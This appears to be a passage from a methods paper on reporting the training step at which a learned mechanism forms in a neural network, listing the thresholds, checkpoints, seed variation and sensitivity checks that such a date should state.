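A short description of the dating rule prevents much of the confusion over dates. For example, *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* dates learning in its first experiment to the first evaluation with 100% accuracy on held-out examples and a normalised geometric error below 0.5, provided that both last for ten evaluations. The second experiment requires only 90% accuracy at one evaluation, so the dates from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

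A reported formation date should state:

- the quantity measured, the test inputs, and whether the score belongs to one chosen head, the best head or the whole model;
- the level or tolerance, how long the score must stay there, and any smoothing or interpolation;
- whether the researchers fixed the rule before seeing the curves, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* did before training its confirmatory networks;
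- the checkpoints on either side of the date, in both steps and tokens;
- how many seeds formed the mechanism, how widely their dates varied, and how any average treats the seeds that did not form it;
- the noise floor and the number of false alarms, with the number and kind of runs used to count them;
- how far the date moves with other reasonable levels, another form of interpolation and fewer checkpoints;
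- which interventions, if any, show that the mechanism was working at that date;
- for a forecast, the lead time, the width and coverage of its intervals, and how well a constant date would have done.
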